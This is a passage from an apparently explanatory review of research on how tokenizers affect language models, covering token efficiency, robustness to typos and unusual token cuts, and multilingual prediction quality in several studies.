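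Ahuja, Vaddamanu and Patra (2025), in *EfficientXLang*, studied the second factor. They asked three open models, in English, to solve mathematics problems while reasoning in one of eight languages. The two Qwen models often ignored the requested language (one reasoned in Spanish only 6% of the time), so their token counts are hard to interpret. DeepSeek R1 followed the instruction at least 90% of the time. On MATH500, the easiest set, R1 used 6% to 38% fewer tokens in the other seven languages than in English, and its accuracy was 74% or 75% in all of them. The results differed on the AIME 2025 competition problems. The table uses the study's figures, and the last column divides tokens by accuracy.

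| Reasoning language | Tokens per problem | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7,980 | 66 | 12,090 |
| Russian | 6,920 | 60 | 11,530 |
| Chinese | 6,350 | 55 | 11,540 |
| Spanish | 5,060 | 55 | 9,210 |
| Arabic | 5,010 | 53 | 9,450 |
| Hindi | 5,920 | 50 | 11,840 |
| Turkish | 5,420 | 50 | 10,830 |
| Korean | 4,170 | 46 | 9,060 |

The abstract says that reasoning in other languages "preserves accuracy", but on these problems it lost between 6 and 20 points.

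Most of the savings probably come from shorter reasoning. Ahuja and colleagues had GPT-4o translate the reasoning into English and report that it was still shorter than R1's English reasoning. They don't give the translated lengths separately, so it is unknown how much shorter reasoning and the tokenizer each affect the savings. If Hindi mathematical text took 1.5 times as many tokens as the same text in English, R1's Hindi reasoning would be only half as long as its English reasoning once translated, and the extra tokens would cancel about half of the saving.

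One example suggests that Qwen 3 skips repeated checks when it reasons in Chinese. When it simplified √242 in English, it found the factors, checked the result by squaring it, considered starting with a different factor, and confirmed the answer again. In Chinese, it found the factors and stopped. Repeated checks are unnecessary on an easy problem, but they may catch mistakes on a hard one, which would explain the lower AIME scores.

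Ahuja and colleagues also report that GPT-4o, acting as judge, usually preferred the translated reasoning to the English original. They showed it only problems that R1 had solved in both languages and told it to favour concise answers, so its preference is weak evidence about which language is better for reasoning.

*Chinese Language Is Not More Efficient Than English in Vibe Coding* (2026) found no support in programming tasks for the popular belief that Chinese is more efficient. Whether Chinese took more or fewer tokens than English depended on the model. The study also points out that a language with shorter reasoning can use more tokens overall if it fails more often and the user has to try again. This did not happen with R1 on the AIME problems, where every other language used fewer tokens per correct answer than English. But Chinese saved only about 5%, and only someone who can tell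 which answers are wrong would benefit.

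## Models trained alike except for the tokenizer

Researchers isolate the effect of a tokenizer by training the same model from scratch several times, on the same text and with the same settings, changing only the tokenizer. If two of these models differ by more than chance would explain, the cause is the tokenizer or something that changed along with it.

Every comparison requires a full training run, so the models are small. Most have between 130 million and 2 billion parameters, while the largest model in the African exam study has 405 billion. Schmidt, Reddy and colleagues (2024), in *Tokenization Is More Than Compression*, trained 54 English models. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models on five languages, and Meister and colleagues trained 123 on 31 languages. Lopardo and colleagues compared 159 models, of which they trained 100 themselves and took the rest from the sets by Schmidt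 and Altıntaş.

### Equal tokens or equal text

Altıntaş and colleagues trained all their models for the same number of steps, on about 100 billion tokens each, but the amount of text this covered depended on the tokenizer. It came to 100 GB with ByT5's byte-level tokenizer, 278 GB with Comma's 64,000-entry tokenizer, and 471 GB with Gemma 2's 256,000-entry tokenizer, 4.7 times as much as with ByT5's.

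The alternative is to train every model on the same text. The ByT5 version would then need 4.7 times as many steps as the Gemma 2 version, and a model usually improves the longer it trains. This would favor tokenizers that compress badly, whereas training on equal numbers of tokens favors tokenizers that compress well, because their models are trained on more text.

Most researchers train each model on the same number of tokens because developers pay for computation and want to know which tokenizer gives the best model for the money. That is a sensible practical question, but it is different from asking whether it matters how text is split.

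The extra text can affect BPB as much as the choice of tokenizer. Meister and colleagues trained some models for longer or shorter periods with the same tokenizer and estimated that doubling the amount of text lowers BPB by 0.013 to 0.028. Many of the differences they found between tokenizers are no larger than this. In their data, tokenizers with more bytes per token gave models with lower BPB, but after they adjusted for the amount of text each model was trained on, this link was statistically significant under only one of four versions of the adjustment. They suspect that some earlier evidence in favour of good compression also came from differences in the amount of training text.

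The models also differ in size, because every vocabulary entry needs its own vector. Lopardo and colleagues point out that for this reason alone, the 14 models from Altıntaş's group range from 1.3 to 2.3 billion total parameters.

### Fourteen existing tokenizers

Altıntaş and colleagues used existing tokenizers from companies and research groups, including those of GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3. They trained each model on 40 billion tokens of English and 15 billion each of Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi. If two vocabularies shared a token, both models started with the same random vector for it, which removed one source of accidental differences between them.

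On ordinary benchmarks, the tokenizer made a modest difference. Lopardo and colleagues averaged each model's scores in each language and found a gap between the best and worst models of 3.4 to 8.0 percentage points, or 4.5 on average. Scores on single benchmarks varied much more, ranging from 36% to 82% on a test of analogies. Models with larger vocabularies tended to score better, but the link was significant only in Italian. The XGLM, BLOOM and Gemma 2 tokenizers all have about 250,000 entries, yet the models trained with them are scattered across the ranking.

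Altıntaş's group was more interested in what happens when text is misspelled or oddly formatted. They wrote 40 easy questions, such as what the capital of France is, and kept only those that more than 70% of the models answered correctly. Native speakers translated the questions and then altered them in ways that real users might. They typed Turkish *ş* as *s*, as people do on an English keyboard, deleted spaces, introduced typos, and replaced ordinary letters with circled or double-struck Unicode ones. Further sets covered arithmetic and science. The score is the relative drop in accuracy:

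drop = (accuracy on clean questions − accuracy on altered questions) ÷ accuracy on clean questions

A model that scores 90% on the clean questions and 72% on the altered ones has a drop of 0.20. Here are six of the 14, with "noise" standing for typos, missing spaces and similar faults:

| Tokenizer | Vocabulary | Noise, English | Noise, other languages | Unicode styling | All alterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
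| TokenMonster | 32,000 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| ByT5 | 259 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| XGLM | 256,008 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 200,000 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.2 | 128,256 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Tekken (Mistral) | 130,000 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Average of all 14 | | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

A typo can turn a familiar token into several unfamiliar ones. After a spacing error in the Turkish *gün sayısı* ("number of days"), one tokenizer produced *gün*, *s*, *ay* and *ısı*, and the last two happen to be the Turkish words for "month" and "heat". With a byte-level tokenizer, a typo changes only the bytes it touches.

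Formatting can be just as damaging. All 14 models recognised m^3 as a unit of volume. Eight recognised it with the dollar signs that the typesetting language LaTeX uses around formulas, and only two did when the 3 was also in braces.

XGLM's tokenizer avoids the trouble with styled letters by converting them to plain ones before splitting the text. This loses information that no training can recover. For example, a superscript ² becomes an ordinary 2, so the model can't distinguish the two in its input or produce the superscript in its output.

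TokenMonster, a tokenizer with a small vocabulary built only from English text, had the best average. Most tokenizers use different tokens for "hello" with and without a space in front, but TokenMonster uses the same token for both. The researchers suspect that this consistency helps, though they did not test it separately.

But the TokenMonster model was also less accurate on the clean questions, scoring 88% in English against 98% for the Gemma 2 version, and 68% against 82% in Turkish. Relative drops make a model with lower clean accuracy look more robust, because its accuracy has less room to fall before it reaches the level of guessing. Multiplying each model's average clean accuracy by the fraction left after its average drop gives about 66% for TokenMonster and 64% for Gemma 2, so the two are close on altered questions.

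The same problem affects a test of a different scoring method. The researchers kept Gemma 2's tokenizer but calculated the model's probabilities over bytes instead of tokens, an approach similar to the character-level sums of Vieira and colleagues. Clean accuracy fell from 86% to 65%, so the model probably got more of the altered questions wrong than before, even though the drop shrank from 0.26 to 0.17, which would suggest much greater robustness if read alone.

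To check whether the amount of text mattered, the group retrained four of the models on identical text.

| Tokenizer | Tokens for the same text (billions) | Drop with equal tokens | Drop with equal text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 169.8 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 | 114.9 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.2 | 104.9 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 2 | 100.2 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

They conclude that the text budget does not explain differences in robustness. The table supports a weaker conclusion. Comma was the only one of the four that stood out, and its lead disappeared. The two Llama runs had the same number of steps and essentially the same text in a slightly different order, yet their results differ by 0.03. Thirteen of the 14 original models lie between 0.22 and 0.27, so ranking them by their averages makes little sense. XGLM's advantage on styled letters is far too large to come from this kind of variation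 between runs.

### Does a bigger model fix it?

Altıntaş and colleagues also trained models of three sizes with the Llama 3.2 tokenizer. The sizes leave out the vectors for the vocabulary.

| | 300 million parameters | 1 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean questions | 78% | 87% | 93% |
| Drop, English spelling and grammar errors | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Drop, English noise | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
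| Drop, noise in other languages | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Drop, Unicode styling | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Drop, all alterations | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.22 |

Because the average hardly changes, they argue that tokenizer design matters more for robustness than model size. But the averages combine two different patterns. The damage from typos and similar noise roughly halved between the smallest model and the largest, with the same tokenizer throughout, so much of it is a training artefact by the definition used here. The damage from styled letters did not shrink at all. That could be an intrinsic effect, or the training text could have contained too few circled letters for a model of any size to learn them.

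Only one tokenizer went through all three sizes. Whether TokenMonster would keep its lead at 7 billion parameters is therefore unknown.

### Thirty-one languages

Meister and colleagues built most of their tokenizers themselves, which let them change one design choice at a time. All 54 tokenizers have about 128,000 entries. The main models have 1.27 billion parameters and were each trained on 9.2 billion tokens from a 25 GB mixture. English made up 37% of the mixture, 30 other languages a third, and mathematics and code the rest. The languages had very unequal shares, as they do on the web, with 4.5 GB of Russian and 17 MB of Tamil.

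Language accounted for 99.4% of the variation in BPB, yet the tokenizer had a measurable effect in all 31 languages. This can happen when scores differ far more between languages than between tokenizers. For example, one language might score 1.50 with the first tokenizer and 1.53 with the second, while another scores 0.60 and 0.62. BPB differs between languages partly because the same content takes a different number of bytes in each. The same FLORES sentences average 124 bytes in Chinese, 159 in German and 356 in Bengali.

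Retraining a model with the same tokenizer and a different random start changed a language's BPB by about 0.002. When the tokenizer changed, the largest difference was about 0.06, in Chinese.

Which tokenizer is better often depends on the language. For two tokenizers and two languages picked at random, the same tokenizer is better in both languages about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Sixteen of the 54 tokenizers came first in at least one language.

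The researchers also compared 25 pairs of tokenizers that differed in a single choice. These were some of the changes in average BPB over the 31 languages, where a positive number means worse predictions and anything below about 0.003 could be chance:

| Change | Effect on average BPB |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary built from English text only | +0.039 |
| Unigram instead of BPE | +0.032 |
| Parity-aware BPE instead of ordinary BPE | +0.020 |
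| Tokens that span several words (SuperBPE) | +0.013 |
| GPT-2's pretokenization rules instead of GPT-4o's | −0.002 |

Unigram may look worse than it is, because the software that built these vocabularies performs worse than the original implementation. Changing the pretokenization rules moved the average by only 0.007 at most, even though such rules can strongly affect token counts.

Parity-aware BPE and multi-word tokens, two of the redesigns that reduce token counts for many languages, made predictions worse here. Liu and colleagues had reported that SuperBPE improved performance by an average of 4% across 30 benchmarks. They trained English models with 8 billion parameters and measured benchmark scores, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but the advantage does not carry over to every setting.

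Languages with less training text were more sensitive to the choice of tokenizer. The correlation between a language's share of the training text and the spread of its BPB across tokenizers was −0.52, and −0.69 among the 28 languages that put spaces between words. Some of this may be noise, because these languages also varied more between runs with the same tokenizer. The effect of the amount of text is also hard to separate from that of script, because most of the languages with little text use non-Latin alphabets. Considered separately, script accounted for more of the spread than the amount of text did.

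The findings are more encouraging for a developer choosing one tokenizer for all users. The tokenizer with the best average BPB ranked no lower than 11th out of 54 in any of the ten languages with the least text. Extending a vocabulary's training text from six major languages to all 31 improved predictions for 30 of them. The change for English was too small to measure, even though English had to share vocabulary entries with more languages and the attempts to shrink token counts showed that those entries are scarce.

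### More vocabulary for Tamil

Leaving a language out of the tokenizer's training text raised its BPB in all 31 cases, by as much as 0.264 in Chinese. However, Meister and colleagues tested two ways of giving low-resource languages a larger share of that text, and both made results worse.

The researchers first gave the 30 non-English languages equal weight in the text used to build the vocabulary, for five different tokenizer designs. In all five, average BPB across the 15 languages with the smallest shares rose by 0.003 to 0.018. They then reversed the shares, so that the languages with the least training text got the most vocabulary. Tamil got the most, and its sentences took 38% as many tokens as before. Its BPB rose by 0.267, more than that of any other language, even though the researchers adjusted the training length so that both models read about the same amount of text.

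The models had all gone through their training text two to three times, because 25 GB was not enough for the planned number of tokens. Such repetition is normal for low-resource languages, which have too little text to avoid it. To remove the repetition, the researchers reran the comparison on a larger mixture with the same proportions, in which no document appeared twice.

| Language | Change in BPB, repeated text | Change in BPB, text read once |
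|---|---|---|
| Tamil | +0.267 | +0.139 |
| Bengali | +0.262 | +0.100 |
| Hebrew | +0.072 | −0.006 |
| Korean | +0.047 | −0.009 |
| Average of 31 languages | +0.026 | +0.012 |

Both columns compare the same two tokenizers, so they would match if the vocabulary alone caused the harm. If repetition alone caused it, the right-hand column would be close to zero everywhere. For Hebrew and Korean, the harm was a training artefact, because it disappeared when the text changed and the tokenizers stayed the same. For Tamil, about half of the harm remained, so the effect of the vocabulary depends on how much Tamil text the model is trained on and how often that text is repeated.

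The remaining half may not be intrinsic either. Judging by the proportions, even the larger mixture held at most about 50 megabytes of Tamil, and nobody has run the comparison with a hundred times as much Tamil.

The reason a bigger vocabulary hurts is not fully clear. The researchers suspected that longer Tamil tokens occur in so few places that the model memorises those places when it rereads them. But in their own checks, entries that appeared ten times or fewer in training accounted for at most 14% of the loss. Common tokens were affected too. In Tamil, tokens that existed in both vocabularies and appeared about equally often took 1.6 times as many bits with the new vocabulary. Having fewer tokens per sentence may also have hurt by leaving the model fewer Tamil tokens to learn from, but adding Tamil text to make up the number still left a gap of 0.233 between the tokenizers.

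The effect is clearer in 183 languages the models never trained on. Some tokenizers in the study drew their vocabulary from text in a much wider range of languages. In those 183 languages, BPB was 0.20 to 0.42 higher with these tokenizers than with their counterparts, whose vocabularies had fewer entries for those languages.

*TokEval*, which uses a similar set of models, offers a plausible reason. When the tokenizer's vocabulary has no entries for an unfamiliar language, it splits the text into short, common pieces, and the model spreads probability among them. Adding entries for that language produces long tokens that the model has rarely seen, and it makes confident but wrong predictions.

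Repeated text in the training data can change which tokenizer is best. Meister and colleagues retrained 11 models on text without repeats. The ranking by average BPB stayed almost the same, with a correlation of 0.93 between the two sets of runs, but the correlation was 0.23 for Hindi and −0.11 for Chinese. For Chinese, the ranking from one set of runs was therefore no use for choosing a tokenizer for the other.

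For Tamil speakers, this means that a change that makes tokens cheaper can also make the model's predictions worse. A company that gives Tamil more vocabulary would probably also have to train on more Tamil. The researchers recommend starting with a vocabulary divided among languages in the same proportions as the training text, and checking any departure from it. They tested this with one model size, one vocabulary size and one training recipe, and measured how well the models predict Tamil text, not how well they answer questions in it.

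### One vocabulary entry at a time

Two tokenizers usually differ in thousands of entries, so comparing matched models can't show what any single entry does. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) estimates this without training a new model for every entry. The last piece that BPE adds to a vocabulary and the first it leaves out are about equally common, and only the arbitrary size of the vocabulary separates them. If models give strings just inside the cut-off a higher probability than similar strings just outside it, inclusion in the vocabulary must be the cause.

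*TokEval* reports that, in a small model, giving a string its own token could raise its probability up to 17-fold, or about 4 bits, compared with writing it as two tokens. For example, a word with a probability of 17 in 1,000 as a single token might have a probability of only 1 in 1,000 as two.

This is a maximum, and typical effects are smaller. The result also seems to conflict with the theorem of Gastaldi and colleagues that a lossless tokenizer does not affect the probability of a text when data are unlimited. Both can hold if the effect comes from learning with finite data, in which case more training should reduce it.

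### Predicting a model from its tokenizer

Training a model for every tokenizer takes a lot of compute, so researchers would like a metric that lets them identify the best tokenizer in advance. The oldest proposed metric is compression. Schmidt and colleagues trained 54 English models to test whether BPE works well because it produces few tokens. They varied how they built the vocabulary, what they started it from, the pretokenization rules, and how they split text using the finished vocabulary. Fewer tokens did not reliably give better models.

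Lopardo and colleagues extended the search to 29 metrics, 48 benchmarks and nine languages. They combined 45 of Schmidt's models and the 14 from Altıntaş's group with 100 new ones. They trained each new model on one of five languages (English, Thai, Urdu, Amharic or Vietnamese), with a vocabulary of 8,192 to 114,688 entries, and scaled the amount of training text for each language by its byte premium.

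The choice of tokenizer affected scores in all three sets. Average scores differed by up to 5.0 points among Schmidt's models and by 1.7 to 3.8 points among the new ones, depending on the language. No metric predicted the scores well. Nineteen of the 29 had a statistically significant correlation with performance, but the strongest predictor, the number of vocabulary entries that begin with a space, had a correlation of only 0.27 and accounted for about 7% of the variation. No combination of two metrics accounted for more than 9%.

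The correlations also changed direction between languages and sets of models. One metric describes how steeply token frequencies fall from the most common token to the rarest. Among the models from Altıntaş's group, its correlation with a grammar test was −0.48 in English and +0.26 in Italian. Among the new English models it was 0.07. The researchers also tried their own metric of whether tokens look like natural units of the language. In Altıntaş's set, it had a strong correlation with English performance (−0.85), but in the opposite direction from their prediction. It had no consistent relationship with performance in the new models.

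They also checked whether models that do well on spelling tasks, such as counting letters, do better in general. Some critics treat failure on these tasks as a sign of a bad tokenizer. Only the models from Altıntaş's group could do the tasks, and among those models only a 40-question Farsi test correlated significantly with average performance. Spelling ability is therefore a poor predictor of a model's other abilities at this size. The result is weak evidence about large models, which can do many of the spelling tasks.

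Meister and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about metrics. They measured nine metrics separately in all 31 languages and used them to train a simple statistical model to predict which of two tokenizers would give the lower average BPB. The model was right for 89% of the pairs that included a tokenizer from a family it had not seen, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common answer. Its accuracy was 74% when it used a single value of each metric per tokenizer instead of one for each language.

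Both groups calculated most of their metrics with the software from *TokEval*, so the disagreement does not come from the metrics. Meister's group tried to predict BPB for models that shared one recipe and differed only in their tokenizer, while Lopardo's group tried to predict benchmark scores across sets of models with different sizes, languages and training texts.

BPB and benchmark scores can be almost uncorrelated. When Meister's group ran their models on the questions from Altıntaş's group, the correlation between accuracy and average BPB was −0.05. The correlation was stronger, −0.52, on a test of everyday cause and effect. A metric that predicts BPB perfectly could therefore be useless for predicting scores on some of the benchmarks.

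*TokEval* found this split within one study. Five metrics that describe compression or token frequencies correlated significantly with BPB on the training languages. The strongest correlation was −0.80, for Rényi efficiency, the balance score proposed by Zouhar and colleagues. None of the five predicted accuracy on the programming test, and only trigram entropy, which measures how hard the next token is to predict from the two before it, predicted accuracy on either of the two grammar tests. Its correlation with accuracy on the multilingual grammar test was 0.48. The only metric that significantly predicted programming accuracy measured whether token boundaries line up with the units of the code, and its correlation seems to come from how different vocabularies handle line breaks.

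An accuracy of 89% also overstates how useful the metrics are, because many of the pairs are easy. *TokEval* used its metrics to rank the Llama 3 tokenizer among 39 others by BPB and predicted it would come first, but it came 21st. Many tokenizers near the top differ by less than two runs of the same model from different random starts. Metrics can rule out bad candidates, but a developer still has to train models to choose among the good ones.

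Designing a tokenizer to score well on a metric would also be a mistake. *TokEval* cites Cognetta and colleagues (2024), who built tokenizers whose Rényi efficiency can rise without limit while the resulting models get worse.

### What small models leave open

These models barely have many of the abilities that people care about. On Belebele, a reading test with four possible answers per question, the models from Meister and colleagues scored between 22.6% and 27.2%. Guessing gives 25%, so the test can't be used to compare tokenizers. Nor can the multi-step reasoning in the previous section, because these models can't do it.

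Even when models do better than chance, the differences between tokenizers can be smaller than the noise. *TokEval* includes a second set of models trained on mathematics and code. On a test of short programming problems, a model's score varied by about 6 points between random starts, more than the gap between any two neighbouring models in the ranking.

Vocabulary size is hard to study in small models because a larger vocabulary also makes the model much larger. Among the 350-million-parameter English models from Lopardo and colleagues, larger vocabularies gave clearly better results, but the vectors for the vocabulary also grew from 17 million parameters to 201 million. In a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, the same vocabulary would be a tiny part of the total.

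None of these models had instruction training either. Zheng and colleagues found that this training can change how well a model handles unfamiliar tokens.

The ranking of tokenizers seems to change slowly with model size, at least for BPB. Meister and colleagues trained models with 17 of their tokenizers at three smaller sizes, from 220 to 600 million parameters. Ranking the tokenizers by the BPB of these small models put 83% to 88% of pairs in the same order as ranking them by the average BPB of the 1.27-billion-parameter models. The sizes compared span a sixfold range, though, and the largest commercial models are hundreds of times bigger than any of these models.

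## Feeding a trained model the same text cut differently

Retokenization requires no new training, so researchers can compare a trained model's answers to the same text cut in different ways.

Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, use the word *revolution* as an example. Their toy vocabulary contains the single letters and the pieces *re*, *ol*, *ution* and *revolution*. Three of the possible cuts are:

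| Cut | Tokens |
|---|---|
| revolution (canonical) | 1 |
| re·v·ol·ution | 4 |
| r·e·v·o·l·u·t·i·o·n | 10 |

This vocabulary allows nine cuts, and the eight non-canonical ones average seven tokens, so a random cut is usually much finer than the canonical one. To draw each cut equally often, a program counts how many complete cuts begin with each possible first piece (four for *r*, four for *re* and one for *revolution*) and chooses the first piece in those proportions. If it gave the three pieces equal chances, it would pick the whole word a third of the time instead of a ninth.

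All nine ways of cutting the text decode to the same ten bytes, and the model keeps the same weights and vocabulary. Only the token boundaries and, usually, the number of tokens change. A typo or a paraphrase would also change the wording, and a different tokenizer would need a different model.

Models train almost entirely on canonical cuts, so a drop in accuracy on other cuts partly measures how unfamiliar those cuts are. The drop can't show that the canonical cut is a good one, since a model trained only on re·v·ol·ution would presumably do badly on "revolution" as a single token. But a model that stays accurate on unfamiliar cuts must have learned something about how its tokens are spelled.

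### How much models lose in English

The sum over segmentations, from the theory of tokenizers, includes the probability that a model gives to unusual cuts. Zheng and colleagues tested how well models answer questions when the prompt itself is cut in an unusual way. They cut the prompts of 20 English benchmarks either at random or into single characters. The table gives the average share of their normal scores that three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters kept.

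| Model | Random cuts (%) | Single characters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4 | 90.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7 | 79.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1 | 62.0 |

The abstract gives the figures for Qwen2.5, the most robust of the three. OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, did far worse. On an easy set of multiple-choice science questions, its accuracy fell from 85.4% to 48.4% with random cuts and to 36.4% with single characters, not far above the roughly 25% expected from guessing. Qwen2.5's accuracy fell only from 94.4% to 92.2% and 90.8%, respectively.

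The models that kept most of their scores also had the highest scores to begin with, so Zheng and colleagues suggest that stronger models are generally more robust. Three models from three developers are weak evidence for this, since they also differ in tokenizer and training data.

Average accuracy fell as the number of tokens grew. To vary that number, the researchers used BPE-dropout, which skips each merge with a chosen probability. In the toy vocabulary built from *sing* and *king*, skipping the last merge leaves *sing* as s·ing, and skipping more merges breaks it up further.

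Some unusual cuts helped. Zheng and colleagues built four tasks on which they expected the normal tokens to get in the way, and ran them on Llama 3.1 8B:

| Task | Normal cut (%) | Other cut (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Counting a letter in a word | 66.5 | 73.5 |
| Finding words to fit an acronym | 49.7 | 57.4 |
| Choosing the right description of a piece of code | 68.6 | 82.9 |
| Adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers | 36.5 | 70.2 |

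For the first three tasks, the other cut split the text into single characters. For arithmetic, it grouped digits in threes from the right, so a million became 1·000·000. Llama's own tokenizer, like GPT-4's, groups from the left and produces 100·000·0.

The model was the same in both columns, so it could already do nearly twice as many of the sums as it managed with its normal tokens, but a pretokenization rule kept it from doing so. Zheng and colleagues did not test whether more training with the normal grouping would remove the loss, so it is unclear whether the loss is intrinsic. They also picked the tasks to suit the method, so the gains are weak evidence of how much it would help in everyday use.

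### What instruction training changes

A base model, which has only learned to continue text, reacts very differently to an unusual cut. Zheng and colleagues took OLMo 2 and Llama models at several stages of training and gave them everyday requests cut into single characters. They measured spelling by the share of words in the reply that are among the 10,000 most common in English, and the base models scored at most 0.317. One reply to a request for a recipe began "I aam glade tio hear". After supervised instruction training, in which a model learns from examples of requests and good replies, the replies were mostly fluent.

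To find out which part of the training mattered, the researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama base model and changed one thing at a time. With ordinary instruction training, its spelling score was 0.786. Plain "Question" and "Answer" labels worked about as well as the usual chat format. The score fell to 0.070 when the researchers removed all markers between request and reply, and to 0.181 when they split ordinary replies in two and labelled the first half as the request. The model seems to need examples in which a reply is a separate turn from the text before it.

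Their explanation is that models take unusual cuts for misspellings. Two small tests with Llama 3.1 8B support this:

| Test | Base model (%) | Instruction-trained model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a word given in an unusual cut | 90.8 | 92.0 |
| Say which of two words has a misspelling, the other being correct but unusually cut | 48.2 | 55.8 |

The base model and the instruction-trained model both recognised the words, but both did little or no better than guessing at telling an unusually cut word from a misspelled one. The base model continues what looks like badly spelled text with more badly spelled text, while the instruction-trained model has learned to write clean replies to messy requests. So base models mainly lacked the ability to reply properly.

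Supervised training on ordinary, canonically cut examples removed most of that failure, so it is a training artefact.

Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, studied the model's internal vectors during the earlier stage, pretraining. They gave versions of OLMo 2 7B saved at successive points in pretraining the same programming prompts in canonical and unusual cuts. At each layer, they measured the distance between the two vectors for the prompt's last token. As pretraining went on, the distance shrank in every layer they plotted except the last, where it grew.

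The growth at the final layer must come from rescaling, because in this model that layer only rescales the vectors from the layer before it. The vectors may have shrunk faster than the gap between them, in which case the two prompts' vectors moved closer in absolute terms but farther apart relative to their length.

The researchers repeated the measurement with typos in place of unusual cuts and saw the same pattern, including the growth at the end. OLMo 2 was therefore probably learning to handle small disturbances of any kind. Typos are common on the web, so pretraining gives the model plenty of practice with words split into unfamiliar pieces.

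In a further test, Jain and colleagues gave the trained base model a passage tokenized in an unusual way, followed by the same passage in its canonical tokenization. The model's loss on the second copy was about 0.09 bits per token, compared with roughly 3.6 bits when nothing came before it. The model evidently recognised nearly all of the text despite the unusual tokens.

On 164 short Python tasks, its success rate on re-cut prompts also rose during pretraining and jumped with supervised instruction training. The rate for normal prompts rose at the same points and stayed higher throughout. Much of the improvement is better programming in general, and the rise in both rates doesn't show that the gap between them narrowed. Jain and colleagues conclude that robustness follows general competence and does not develop as a separate skill.

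### Twenty-seven languages

English is the easiest case for most tokenizers. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, ran a similar experiment in 27 languages. They tested three instruction-trained models on six tasks, including school mathematics, reading comprehension and multiple-choice exams. The drops below are relative to the score with canonical tokenization.

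| Model | Average score, canonical cut | Drop, random cuts (%) | Drop, single characters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9 | 23.7 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 64.7 | 11.4 | 16.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74.4 | 9.9 | 20.9 |

Llama 3.1 8B lost about 12% in the English study with random cuts. Its average loss across 27 languages is roughly double that, though the benchmarks differ. Which model loses least also depends on how the text is cut. Gemma started with higher scores than Qwen and lost least with random cuts, but Qwen lost least when the text was cut into single characters, so robustness did not simply follow ability in this comparison.

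Within one model family, larger models did lose less. Ghosh and Jyothi tested three sizes of Qwen3 on the two tasks with short written answers. With random cuts, the drop on reading comprehension was 14.6% at 4 billion parameters, 12.0% at 8 billion and 10.8% at 14 billion. On mathematics it was 21.1%, 19.9% and 16.2%. The tokenizer stayed the same, so part of the loss comes from training, but going from 4 to 14 billion parameters removed only about a quarter of it. On the multiple-choice tasks, the smallest model often ignored the instructions, so its figures there are unusable.

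Longer inputs alone could explain some of the damage, so the researchers repeated one benchmark with unusual cuts that were at most 5% longer than the canonical ones. They report that the loss "largely persists". Accuracy fell by about 2.8 percentage points, averaged over the 24 languages they list. The scores appear to come from Qwen3 8B, which lost 6.5 points on the same benchmark with random cuts of any length. Where the cuts fall therefore matters even when the length hardly changes. It is hard to say how much of the gap between the two losses comes from length, because cuts that keep the length nearly the same may also leave more of the original tokens intact.

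The languages differed widely under this control. English lost 0.1 points and French gained 0.4, while Hungarian lost 7.8 and Arabic 5.3.

Ghosh and Jyothi link the differences to fragmentation, their name for fertility. Their abstract states that more fragmented languages are significantly more sensitive to unusual cuts. The statistical test behind this compares questions within one language. For each question in a science benchmark, they predicted whether the model would answer correctly with an unusual cut, given whether it had answered correctly with the canonical one and how fragmented the question was. Here are the coefficients for fragmentation in the four languages they list, with a negative number meaning that fragmented questions were more fragile:

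| Language | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| English | −1.114 |
| Chinese | −0.967 |
| Italian | −0.146 |
| Basque | −0.138 |

In English, one extra token per word cuts the odds of a correct answer to about a third. In Basque and Italian it cuts them by about 13%, a weak effect. The study gives a significance level only for English (p = 0.021). All four effects are in the same direction, but a comparison between questions can't establish that splitting words into more pieces makes Basque as a whole more fragile than English. Differences in training text could also be responsible, as in the studies of fertility and exam scores.

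Ghosh and Jyothi left nine languages out of the main results: Armenian, Bengali, Gujarati, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Nepali, Tamil and Telugu. Qwen's tokenizer already splits text in these languages almost into characters, so there are few other ways to cut it. With Qwen's vocabulary, many Armenian sentences can be cut in only one valid way, and a Gujarati sentence can be cut in about 13 ways on average, compared with about 10⁶⁰ with Gemma's.

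An appendix gives scores for seven of these languages on the science benchmark, of which Bengali, Gujarati and Telugu are examples:

| Language | Qwen3, canonical (%) | Qwen3, characters (%) | Gemma 3, canonical (%) | Gemma 3, characters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 57.7 | 53.0 | 65.6 | 47.0 |
| Gujarati | 54.3 | 52.8 | 60.8 | 50.3 |
| Telugu | 42.7 | 42.0 | 44.8 | 36.0 |

Qwen looks robust here, but only because its normal tokens are already close to the worst case. A small drop in performance can mean either that a model copes well with different token splits or that its normal splits were already about as bad, so the drop is a poor guide to how well the model handles a language.

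Gemma did better than Qwen in all seven languages with normal tokens, but Qwen did better in six of the seven with single characters. The two models differ in many ways, but the obvious explanation is familiarity, since Qwen was trained on text in these languages split almost into single characters. If so, splitting text finely is not harmful in itself, or is at least much less harmful to a model trained that way.

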